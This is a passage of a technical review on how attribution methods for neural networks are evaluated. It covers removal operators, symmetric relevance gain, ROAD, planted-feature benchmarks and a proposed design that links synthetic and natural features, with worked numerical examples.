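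All 26 cases used feature ablation, so these scores average over many cases but only one removal operator. The three leading methods compare the input with a baseline, which is often zero. If the ablation also filled the gaps with zeros, part of their lead may come from this match, and adding more networks would only make the lead look more certain. Duan and colleagues suggest that a more diverse set of cases makes missingness bias "more neutralized", but they did not test this. Diverse cases would not remove a preference that the fill creates in every network, because averaging only cancels errors that differ between networks.

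### When one operator might be enough

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, advise against running every test with many removal operators. They compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets and found that results from different kinds of test, such as deletion and Sensitivity-N, correlated weakly, while results from the same test with different fills mostly correlated well. For most-relevant-first deletion on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.87 between constant and blur fills, 0.85 between constant and random fills, and 0.75 between blur and random fills. They conclude that the fills provide largely redundant information and recommend first deciding which fill suits the data and the model.

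These correlations can be high even when changing the fill changes the winner, as it did in the experiments, because they don't compare attribution methods with each other. Gevaert and colleagues correlated each method's scores between fills across the images, then averaged the correlations over the methods. Suppose method P has deletion scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three images with one fill and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 with another. Method Q has 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 with the first fill and 0.12, 0.22 and 0.32 with the second. Both methods have a perfect correlation between the fills, because the third image always has the highest score and the first the lowest. Yet P has the lower, and therefore better, score on every image with the first fill, and Q does with the second.

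High correlations like these may mainly reflect differences between images, because an image that the network classifies very confidently tends to keep a high output for longer under any fill. The deletion tests also masked at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how much the choice of fill can change the scores. For insertion, where the fill covers most of the image, the correlation between scores with a constant fill and scores with random values was only 0.54.

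Their advice still holds when there is a good reason to use one particular fill, such as when the images have a uniform background. Different kinds of test also correlate only weakly, which is a reason not to average their scores. A mean of deletion and Sensitivity-N scores would combine a test of the attributions' order with a test of their numerical values, and a good score on one could offset a poor score on the other.

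### Publishing every score

The most informative option is to publish every method's score under every operator and mark the cells where the method uses the same operator as the test, as in the table for the three-feature example. Readers can then compute any average, leave out any operator and see how much worse a method scores outside its marked cells. If a method also leads in all the unmarked cells, sharing an exact operator cannot explain its lead. Mixtures need a mark in the column of every operator they draw on, and methods trained on the test score need one in every column they were trained on.

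The table needs no more computation than an average over the same operators, but it may not yield a single winner, and it does not mark near ties. It also does not show whether an operator is any good, though adding a row for random attributions helps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that tests that delete pixels, blur them or replace them with the channel mean often fail to separate established attribution methods from random maps. The paper proposes an inpainting operator that separated them better, though inpainting can restore what it removes. If a random map scores as well as the real methods under some operator, that operator's column adds mostly noise to an average, and a researcher has good reason to drop it for all methods.

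## Combining most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal

A deletion test can remove the most relevant features first or the least relevant first, and attribution methods often rank differently under the two orders. Averaging over removal operators does not reduce this disagreement. Researchers have tried to reduce it by filling in removed features in a way that makes the orders agree better, or by subtracting one order's score from the other's.

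### What the shape of the gap reveals

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trace part of the disagreement between the two removal orders to the shape of the removed region. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the retrained network can recognise a class from that shape, as with the bird-shaped hole. If accuracy therefore stays high when the most relevant pixels are removed first, a good attribution gets a bad score. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, high accuracy counts as good, so the same leak improves the score.

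Rong and colleagues split the information that a filled image carries about its class into three parts:

class information in the filled image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − information that the mask still adds once the filled image is known

With a constant fill, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing. The mask therefore adds no information beyond the filled image, so the last term is zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the result. A fill that conceals the mask makes the last term larger, which offsets the second term.

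The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10's small photographs. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on complete images. When they ran ROAR with the dataset's mean colour as the fill, this smoothed version ranked last among four variants of integrated gradients under most-relevant-first removal and first under least-relevant-first removal.

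Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share an edge with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect exact averages. With this fill, smoothed integrated gradients ranked first among the four variants in both removal orders.

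ROAD (remove and debias) uses the same fill but skips the retraining. Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. On CIFAR-10, rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for most-relevant-first removal and 0.94 for least-relevant-first. With the constant fill, these correlations were 0.15 and 0.09.

The table shows how well the two removal orders agreed on the ranking of eight attribution methods. Food-101 contains larger photographs of dishes. For the last column, a generative network filled the gaps left by removal.

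| Dataset and procedure | Constant fill | Noisy linear | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

Agreement improved substantially on CIFAR-10. On Food-101 it improved only with retraining, which ROAD is meant to avoid. Without retraining, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues describe this fall as slight and note that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences could change the ranking.

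The leak also cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the generative network concealed the mask best, yet the two removal orders agreed less when it filled in the pixels than when simple averages were used. And a network that has not been retrained cannot have learned which gaps go with which class, so without retraining, the better agreement probably came from a fill that disturbs the network less. When the half of the pixels that smoothed integrated gradients ranked lowest was removed, the original network was 58% accurate with the constant fill and 81% accurate with noisy linear imputation.

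### How much room each order leaves

Blücher and colleagues measure how strongly a fill disturbs a network by removing regions in random order. Their reliability score, R, is the area under the resulting curve, which is the average probability the network still gives to the original class over all stages of removal and many random orders.

Let M be the area under the curve for most-relevant-first removal and L the area for least-relevant-first removal. A good attribution has a low M and a high L. (The preprint's formula for the two scores labels these directions the wrong way round, in conflict with its own diagram and with its definition of SRG.) Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so do the areas, which limits how far any attribution can improve on a random order:

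R − M ≤ R

L − R ≤ 1 − R

Suppose a harsh fill gives R = 0.1. The output collapses no matter which regions are removed first, so even a perfect attribution can gain only 0.1 in the most-relevant-first order, but up to 0.9 in the least-relevant-first order. With a gentle fill and R = 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Blücher and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the gaps between different methods' curves grew with R in the most-relevant-first order (correlation 0.88) and shrank with R in the least-relevant-first order (−0.92).

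Adding the two gains removes R:

(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

This is the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG. Its upper limit is 1 for every operator, but how close the best possible attribution comes to that limit depends on the fill.

The argument also requires an output between 0 and 1. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies SRG to the words of a language model's prompt and, in one version, uses perplexity as the output. Perplexity rises as the model's predictions get worse, so a good attribution gets a negative score. Perplexity also has no upper bound, so the two limits no longer add up to a constant.

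The name "reliability" overstates what R measures. An operator that left the image unchanged would score highest, and an inpainting model that restores what the test deleted also scores well. Of the five fills that Blücher and colleagues tried, the diffusion model had the highest R. They have some evidence that its score reflects natural-looking images. On a vision transformer, diffusion lowered the output about as much as dropping the tokens did, and the network's internal activations were similar in both cases.

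R also depends on how a network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50s. One quickly lost confidence when patches of the mean colour covered parts of the image. The other, trained on heavily altered images, still recognised the original class with much of the image missing.

### The 40 setups

Blücher and colleagues tested SRG on 100 ImageNet images in 40 setups, combining five fills (the mean colour, training images, histogram, cv2 and diffusion) with four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet50s. In each setup, they ranked six attribution methods and a random order. The six methods were gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies.

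Most-relevant-first removal produced 17 different rankings, least-relevant-first removal produced 23, and SRG produced 7. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. SRG scores also varied less across the setups, with a variance of 0.0005 for relevance propagation, whose gain over random had a variance of 0.0110 in one removal order and 0.0128 in the other. SRG is the sum of these two gains, so the variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between them. A fill that raised one gain therefore lowered the other by nearly the same amount.

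Blücher and colleagues' results do not fully support the claim in their published abstract that SRG breaks the connection to the removal operator and resolves the disagreement. None of the six methods masks features, so the 40 setups cannot show whether SRG removes the advantage of a matched operator. Their comparison of Shapley values suggests that it does not, since the matched versions nearly always won under SRG too.

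### SRG on a linear model

On an additive model, one can work out exactly what SRG changes. Replacing a feature lowers the output by the same amount whenever it happens. With d features, the one removed in position j is missing from d − j + 1 of the outputs. In the reverse order it is missing from j of them. The total is d + 1 for every feature and every ranking, so the two areas always have the same sum, K:

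M + L = K

L − M = K − 2M

K depends on the model, the input and the operator but not on the attribution, so SRG ranks attribution methods exactly as M does, and the second removal order adds no information. The table shows this for the earlier example with weights (2, 1, 3) and input (3, 4, 1), again using sums of outputs instead of averages.

| Removal order | Zero baseline: M, L | SRG | Baseline (2.5, 0, 0): M, L | SRG |
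|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2, 3 (occlusion with zeros) | 10, 16 | 6 | 25, 21 | −4 |
| B: 2, 3, 1 (occlusion with 2.5, 0, 0) | 15, 11 | −4 | 20, 26 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 (gradient) | 14, 12 | −2 | 24, 22 | −2 |

Each occlusion order still wins on its own baseline, by 10 points, and the gradient still comes second both times.

SRG can be more stable than M only if the model is not additive. A probability that has nearly reached 0 or 1 can't move much further, so a harsh fill compresses the differences in one order and a gentle fill compresses them in the other. SRG corrects for this compression, but not for the choice of what each feature is compared with, which depends on the fill and is the source of the matching advantage.

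### A wider range of fills

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, using 12 attribution methods and 10 fills. They computed SRG as insertion minus deletion. This matches the difference between the two removal orders if both tests use the same fill, because inserting the most relevant features first produces the same inputs as removing the least relevant first, in reverse order, as *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) also points out. The ranking of methods by SRG still changed with the fill, and Picard and colleagues judge it as unstable as the separate insertion and deletion rankings. This is odd, since they elsewhere call insertion fairly stable on this network.

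They do not quantify the instability, and a count of distinct rankings would not be comparable with the earlier count of 7. Seven entries, including the random order, can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while 12 can be ranked in about 479 million. With more methods, some are bound to have similar scores and swap places.

Picard and colleagues' explanation is that the earlier experiment lacked fills that remove a lot of information. This is plausible but untested. The earlier fills did include content from random training images, which sharply lowered the network's confidence. Picard and colleagues also changed both the fills and the attribution methods, and they define deletion on the class score before it is converted to a probability, so the limits of R and 1 − R do not hold. Repeating their analysis with only the milder fills would show whether the harsher ones are responsible.

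Still, the replication refutes the claim that SRG gives consistent rankings under any operator. In the 40 setups, SRG gave consistent rankings for one group of methods and five fills.

### Where the insertion score comes from

Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images. This applies to SRG as well, because L is the insertion curve read backwards. With a good attribution, restoring a few regions is enough to bring the output back up, so the curve is already high, and adding to the area under it, while most of the image is still fill. The better the attribution, the more of its insertion score comes from heavily masked images.

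Picard and colleagues' explanation for the stable insertion rankings is that insertion favours whichever method most quickly restores something recognisable. This may therefore also explain some of SRG's stability.

They also found that most of the area under the deletion curve comes from images near the training data, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The late stages of deletion add little area because the output has already collapsed. An unnatural fill may have caused that collapse, which gives the attribution its low, and therefore good, score.

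In practice, insertion can also dominate the difference. Schinagl and colleagues report that, with a black fill, their basic method had a slightly better deletion score than TIS (0.1195 against 0.1205) but a clearly worse insertion score (0.569 against 0.598). TIS therefore scored higher on insertion minus deletion (0.477 against 0.450). Its lead comes entirely from insertion, which depends more than deletion on heavily masked images.

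### Removing information and staying near the training data

Picard and colleagues found that the standard fills involve a trade-off between removing information and staying near the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell as the fill covered more of the input.

Picard and colleagues' measure of removal is roughly the reverse of Blücher and colleagues' reliability score. When the output stays high, Blücher and colleagues conclude that the network can still process the image properly, while Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill has left information behind. Either reading can be right. We cannot tell from the output alone whether a fill confuses the network or removes evidence cleanly.

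When removed pixels are inpainted, attributions that mark quite different pixels can get similar deletion scores. Picard and colleagues give an example in which one attribution selected random pixels and another selected a structured region, but a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same picture in both cases. They therefore argue that a fill should not depend on the image.

They want the baseline to depend on the network, so they optimise an image to bring the activations entering the last layer close to zero. They start from an image whose spatial frequencies have the same average strengths as those of the training images, and adjust only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear. The resulting images looked very different for different networks.

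Picard and colleagues' measure of removal favours this fill, however. Activations near zero leave almost nothing of the class scores except the last layer's constant terms, so the fill removes information on this definition almost by construction. It also has practical limits:

- The optimisation may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- Each network needs its own fill, so a comparison between networks also compares different fills.
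- The activations are near zero only when the fill covers the whole image. In a non-linear network, a patch of it beside a real dog need not be neutral.

Picard and colleagues show that this fill does better on the two properties they consider desirable, but they do not show that rankings obtained with it are more faithful.

### Stability and correctness

A test can give the same result in all 40 setups and still be wrong, as a test that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would. Agreement between removal operators is evidence of correctness only if their errors are independent, and they share some errors. For example, most operators create sharp borders around the removed region, and networks respond to borders.

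SRG removes some shared errors. Suppose that artefacts of the fill lower the most-relevant-first area by e₁ and the least-relevant-first area by e₂. The measured score is

(L − e₂) − (M − e₁) = (L − M) + (e₁ − e₂)

Removal guided by a random heatmap leaves equally scattered gaps in both orders, so e₁ and e₂ are equal on average and cancel. Combining the orders therefore improves on most-relevant-first removal alone, which can give a noisy heatmap a better score because its gaps are scattered.

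The errors do not cancel if they differ between the orders. Some heatmaps scatter their highest scores over an object and give uniformly low scores to the background. Removing the most relevant pixels first then makes many small holes, while removing the least relevant first clears large connected areas. If the small holes do more damage, e₁ is larger than e₂ and the method's score is too high. If this adds 0.10 to a score that would otherwise be 0.35, the method will rank above a better one that scores 0.40, and it will do so under every fill if every fill creates the same borders.

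Instability does not prove that a test is wrong. In the linear example, the correct ranking changes with the baseline, so a test that gave the same ranking for both baselines would be wrong about at least one of them. Rong and colleagues similarly argue that perfect agreement between the two removal orders might not be desirable, because one attribution method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

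Whether SRG brings rankings closer to the truth is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires a network whose reliance on its inputs is known. On the handmade colour counter, the insertion and deletion rankings were only moderately close to the correct one. Computing SRG on the same network would show whether combining the two removal orders does better. Neither Blücher and colleagues nor Picard and colleagues ran such a test.

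## What the tests show about attributions on real models

An experimenter who plants a feature learns how an attribution method behaves on the network trained with that feature. People who use attributions want to know how the method behaves on some other network, for which nobody has an answer key. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with two premises:

1. The method found the planted feature.
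2. Real models use their features in ways that are similar in the respects that matter to the method.
3. Therefore, people can trust the method on real models.

Label reassignment, handmade weights and the other designs with a known answer can establish the first premise but provide little evidence for the second. Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that results on data with known explanations do not necessarily generalise to the real dataset of interest.

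### How planted features differ from natural ones

Most planted features resemble the watermarks Zhou and colleagues used. They are small and easy to see, and each is enough to determine the label. The features a network uses in an ordinary photograph may have none of these properties, and a method that passes tests with planted features can still fail on them.

Suppose a method's score for each image region is the region's true contribution plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a watermark in one region contributes 10 to the output and the other regions contribute nothing, the method will practically always rank the watermark first. If the same total of 10 instead comes from 20 regions that contribute 0.5 each, a relevant region outscores an irrelevant one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors are equally large in both cases, but a test with a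 watermark cannot reveal them.

Some evidence of this comes from graph networks, which make predictions about linked things, such as the atoms of a molecule. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that leading attribution methods failed on graphs whose correct explanation contained many nodes and links.

A natural feature may also be insufficient on its own. Suppose a network recognises a bird when it detects at least three of its five parts. If all five are visible, removing any one doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives every part a score of zero. Yet occlusion gives full credit to a watermark that alone decides the label. Shapley values also give the watermark full credit, but they give each of the five bird parts one fifth of the credit instead of zero.

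Liu and colleagues compared attributions with the change in output after replacing one feature, and the agreement generally fell as the features became more correlated. LIME's score dropped by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. Some of this drop may not be due to errors in LIME. The test draws the replacement value from the feature's conditional distribution given the other features. When they nearly determine it, the new value is close to the original, so the output hardly changes, however much weight the model puts on that feature.

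Even a new background can change which methods do best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built three datasets for *Assessing Fidelity* that contain the same shapes and differ only in their backgrounds. The methods' average scores imply a rank correlation between the first and third datasets of 0.86 when scored by the work needed to turn the heatmap into the key, but only about 0.5 when scored by overlap with the key. On overlap, GradCAM fell from second place to eighth, and guided backpropagation rose from seventh to first. A separate network was trained on each dataset, so the networks differed as well as the images. Moving from planted data to real data also changes both, and real photographs differ from these images in much more than the background.

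### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Because planted features are easy to find, unreliable methods often find them too. Suppose half of all attribution methods are reliable on real models, and that a test passes 95% of the reliable methods and 60% of the unreliable ones. A pass then raises the probability that a method is reliable from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

A failure lowers it to

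0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

The imbalance comes from how easy the test is. If only 10% of the unreliable methods passed, a pass would raise the probability that a method is reliable to 90%. Planting features that are harder to detect would therefore make a pass stronger evidence of reliability.

A wrong answer key mainly weakens the evidence from failures. Suppose the key is wrong in one test out of five, and in those tests every method has a 70% chance of failing, whether or not it is reliable. A pass still raises the probability that a method is reliable to 60%, but a failure now lowers it only to 28%.

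A method that fails a test may fail only in the settings tested, even if the answer key is correct. Chaszczewicz discusses a check in which researchers replace a network's weights with random ones and see whether the heatmaps change. Many heatmaps hardly changed, but Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that this result depends on the combination of method and task, so it does not prove that the method is insensitive to the weights in general.

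### When the key is wrong

Faber and colleagues (2021) examine incorrect ground truth for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The usual benchmarks are random graphs with small planted patterns called motifs, such as five nodes arranged like a house. The motif determines the label, so an attribution is supposed to highlight it. Faber and colleagues point out that the network may not use the motif, so the blame problem arises here too.

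One reason is that a network can predict a class by default. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a ring. A network gives the class "house" a score of 3 for each house it finds, and always gives the class "ring" a score of 1. It classifies every graph correctly without detecting rings, because "house" scores 3 when a house is present and 0 when it is absent. A key that marks the ring would count a faithful attribution as an error. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in images by including the place where a missing watermark would have been, but a motif that can attach anywhere in a graph has no fixed place to include when it is missing.

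A graph may also contain several patterns that each determine the label, and the network may have learned only one of them. Networks with different architectures can learn different rules for the same labels, so an answer key may be right for one network and wrong for another. A network with low accuracy may not have learned the motif at all.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* notes that on some benchmarks, randomly chosen nodes or links can recover the supposed ground-truth explanation. A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that an attribution is correct, so every comparison should include a random attribution as a baseline.

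Developers whose method fails have a motive to claim that the key is wrong, so they should have to support that claim with evidence from outside the attributions. In the example, replacing the ring with a pattern that belongs to neither class leaves both scores unchanged. This confirms that the network does not use rings, so a developer could fairly dismiss the failure. A developer can't make the same claim about a watermark under random label reassignment if the network's accuracy is well above the threshold, because the network must then use the watermark. The developer could still argue that the network also uses other features as suppressors. That might explain why the method credits features outside the key, but not why it gives the watermark no credit.

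An attribution method can also fail a test because the two define importance differently. If exact Shapley values fail the FunnyBirds correctness test because parts are redundant, they are not wrong about the network.

### Do planted keys and removal tests agree?

If removal tests ranked attribution methods in the same order as planted keys do, researchers would have more reason to trust the tests where no key exists. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) makes this argument for a score that measures necessity, whether the prediction changes without the highlighted part of the graph, and sufficiency, whether that part alone preserves the prediction. On three datasets with known explanations, the score had a strong positive correlation with agreement with the key. The paper concludes that the score should also identify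 the better method on data without a key. This assumes that the correlation carries over to such data, since it was measured only where a key exists. The paper's own attribution method is also based on necessity and sufficiency, so it has an advantage on this score.

*GraphFramEx* (2022) gives a reason to doubt results on synthetic benchmarks. Personalized PageRank performed best on them, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure. Personalized PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them when the walk keeps returning to the node being classified. It uses the graph but not the trained network, so it cannot show what the network relies on. It probably did well because planted motifs tend to lie close to the node being classified.

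Domeniconi and colleagues made a direct comparison for images in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes had random colours, sizes, angles and positions. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test scenes did not appear in training. Three convolutional networks and one transformer reached about 99% accuracy.

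The researchers applied ten attribution methods, five of them relatives of GradCAM, and measured how similar each heatmap was to a mask of the shape. They then checked how well several scores that need no key correlated with this similarity. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using its overall score as the reference. The scores included these three:

- Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens the pixels with low attributions, and measures how far the class probability falls. A small fall counts as good.
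- ROAD, in the form used here, averages the difference between the two removal orders after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels, so it is close to SRG with ROAD's fill.
- ARCC, the researchers' own score, combines ROAD with the compactness of the heatmap and its stability when the method explains the masked image.

ARCC correlated best with the planted key, though ROAD did about as well on FunnyBirds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. This is understandable, since a heatmap that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect Average Drop score. On ImageNet, a heatmap with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about the same as real methods on Average Drop but low on ROAD and ARCC.

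These results are some evidence that a test with both removal orders can track a planted key. They do not show that both orders are better than one, because the comparison did not include ROAD's two orders separately. The paper also does not make clear whether the correlations are across attribution methods or across individual images. As in the study by Gevaert and colleagues, a high correlation across images would not show that a score ranks the methods correctly.

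The case for ARCC is weaker than the case for ROAD, because its designers tested it themselves, on data whose shapes are often very small, and it gives compact heatmaps higher scores. ARCC is the harmonic mean of stability, the ROAD score and compactness, which is one minus the heatmap's average value. Suppose two heatmaps both have a stability of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.6, but one has a compactness of 0.95 and the other 0.4. Their ARCC scores are then 0.78 and 0.57. The compact heatmap is probably better for a small shape, but the broader one may be more faithful for a forest that the network recognises from the whole picture. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

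They nevertheless use ARCC on ImageNet to evaluate their own method, which multiplies heatmaps from several layers of a network. On ResNet18, this raised the score of one GradCAM variant from 0.37 to 0.51. Multiplication tends to leave a smaller bright area, so some of the gain may come from compactness alone. The scores also varied greatly between networks. DeepLIFT had the highest score of any method on VGG11, at 0.54, but scored only 0.07 on the transformer. The best method may therefore depend on the network, even if the score is valid.

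Another limitation of the FunnyBirds comparison is that much of the benchmark's reference score comes from removing parts of the bird, so its agreement with ROAD is partly agreement between two removal tests.

### Artificial copies of real data

Liu and colleagues tried to make the second premise more plausible by generating data that resemble a real dataset. They made an artificial copy of a wine dataset with 11 measurements per wine. They drew normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real measurements, then predicted a quality rating for each artificial wine from the most similar real ones. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the copy differed from the original by 0.20 on average for the features and 0.23 for the ratings. Models trained on the copy and on the original also received similar attributions when tested on real wines.

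The table compares results on this copy with those on a less realistic artificial dataset. The single-removal score is the one that fell as features became more correlated. Monotonicity measures how often the effects of successive features follow the attribution's order. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for dependent features, MAPLE fits local linear models, and breakDown repeatedly picks the feature with the largest effect.

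| Method | Single removal, artificial data | Single removal, wine copy | Monotonicity, artificial data | Monotonicity, wine copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.528 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.368 | 0.517 | 0.547 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.034 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | −0.042 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| Random | 0.002 | −0.007 | 0.525 | 0.529 |

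Under single removal, the order of the methods stayed almost the same, although MAPLE lost nearly all of its score. Under monotonicity, breakDown went from first place to last, behind random attributions. It is unclear how much of the change came from the data, because the model also changed from a neural network to a decision tree. Monotonicity scores also barely differ between real methods and random attributions, so small differences determine the order.

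This kind of copy keeps the correlations between features but can lose more complicated dependencies. Liu and colleagues accept that there is "almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real-world datasets" and describe a trade-off between realism and knowing the true answer.

### When a test removes more for some methods than for others

Comparing planted keys with removal tests is informative only if the removal tests treat the attribution methods equally. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a case where they do not, involving two scores for language models that generate text one token at a time. Both scores use each word's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency score keeps each word with that probability, replaces the other words' vectors with zeros, and measures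 how close the model's output stays to the original. The comprehensiveness score removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes.

A method that gives high attributions overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews, the expected number of retained words ranged from 8 for Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, to 80 for random attributions. Random attributions scored 0.132 on sufficiency, higher than every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words.

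Their correction raises each method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that the average probability equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words and s_i is the attribution of word i. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another gives them (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first set keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. With a target of π = 0.3, the first set needs no change. The second needs a power of about 2.7, which turns it into (0.75, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), so it also keeps 1.2 words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

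After this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score on both of the main language models tested. But on comprehensiveness, random attributions still beat three of the eight methods on average on one model, and on the other they beat all eight on a dataset of short film-review excerpts. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its developers designed it to produce the kind of graded scores that do well on these tests.

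The correction removes one bias but does not show that the remaining differences measure faithfulness. Deletion tests that remove the same number of features for every method do not have this bias. But both these tests and the corrected scores have a more basic limitation: when a method does no better than random, the score alone does not show whether the method or the test has failed. Planting a feature in the same kind of model could help to determine which.

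### A bridging design

None of these comparisons ranks the same methods on planted and natural features in one network. A researcher could do this by adding planted classes to a real dataset:

1. Train the original network on the original data.
2. Take a random selection of training images from all classes, add one of two marks to each at random, and label these images by their marks as two new classes. Leave the remaining images and labels unchanged.
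3. Train a second network with the same architecture and settings on this dataset. Check that it distinguishes the two marks much better than the 50% expected without them, and that it is about as accurate as the original network on the natural classes.
4. Rank the attribution methods on the marked images by how well they match the key.
5. Rank them again on the same images with deletion tests, using both removal orders and operators that none of the methods uses.
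6. Run the same deletion tests on natural images, for both networks.

Here the network has to learn both the natural classes and the marks. If every label were reassigned at random, it would not need to learn anything about the original content.

The deletion tests on marked images should score the answer key alongside the attribution methods. *GInX-Eval* (2023) does this for graph networks, and also tests random scores and a reversed key, which gives the least important links the highest scores. If the real key doesn't score well or the reversed key doesn't score badly, either the deletion test is unsuitable for that network or the key is wrong.

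The design produces four rankings, and comparing them in pairs can show where a disagreement arises.

| Comparison | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| Key and deletion test, both on marked images | The deletion test is unreliable, or it defines importance differently from the key |
| Deletion tests on marked and natural images, same network | The methods, or the test, behave differently on natural features |
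| Deletion tests on natural images, both networks | Adding the marks changed how the network uses natural features |

Suppose the key ranks four methods A, B, C, D. In the same network, the deletion test ranks them A, B, D, C on marked images and C, B, A, D on natural images. The rank correlation between the key and the deletion test on marked images is 0.8, but the correlation between the deletion test's two rankings is −0.4. Since the test agrees well with the key on marked images, the main problem is that rankings on the marks don't carry over to natural features. A real study would need more than four methods, because two unrelated rankings of four match perfectly one time in 24. Repeated training runs would also show how much the rankings vary by chance.

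A harder test of the second premise would repeat the experiment with marks that resemble natural features. A faint texture over the whole image would test spread-out evidence, and two marks that always appear together would test redundancy. Making the class depend on whether two marks match would test interactions, because neither mark would be informative alone. Each version needs its own check that the network uses the marks. When the marks are redundant, the researcher should also change each one separately.

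Agreement would still not prove that the attributions on natural images are correct, because the bridging design relies only on deletion tests there, and those tests can share errors. Chaszczewicz describes a similar objection by Neely and colleagues, that judging one attribution method by its agreement with another assumes one of them is nearly ideal. Agreement would show that the ranking did not depend on using a conspicuous planted feature, which is the main doubt about passing a planted-feature test.

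### What each design can establish

The table assumes that researchers carried out each design properly. For designs that give a score but have no fixed pass mark, a pass means scoring clearly better than random attributions.

| Design | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test with a matched operator | The method predicts the effects of its own removal operator | Its estimates are poor, or interactions make its ranking unsuitable for the test | Whether the operator is a sensible choice |
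| Planted feature without a check on reliance | The attribution agrees with the data key | The method is wrong, or the network does not follow the key | What the network uses |
| Planted feature with reassigned labels | The method finds a feature that the network must use | The method misses that feature, or credits others that may be suppressors | Natural features, especially spread-out or redundant ones |
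| Handmade network | The method handles one known mechanism | The method does not work on every network | Trained networks |
| Networks trained on different labels, or with shortcuts or triggers | The attribution follows a known difference in reliance | The method misses the difference, or training did not produce the intended reliance | How much credit each feature should get |
| Rendered scenes, as in FunnyBirds | The attribution predicts the effects of removing single parts | The attribution is poor, or the parts interact | Photographs and other definitions of importance |
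| Network fine-tuned on masked images | The attribution predicts the effects of familiar gaps | The attribution is poor, or fine-tuning changed what the network uses | Whether the original network relies on the same features |
| Average over removal operators | The method does well for that mixture of fills | The method does badly for the mixture, but may be right for its own baseline | Other fills, and errors that all the fills share |
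| Both removal orders, as in SRG | The method separates important from unimportant regions under that fill | The separation is poor, or the fill's artefacts differ between the orders | Whether a matched operator helped |
| Bridging design | The ranking of methods holds for both planted and natural features in one dataset | The ranking does not carry over, or the deletion test is unreliable | Other datasets and architectures, and errors that the deletion tests share |
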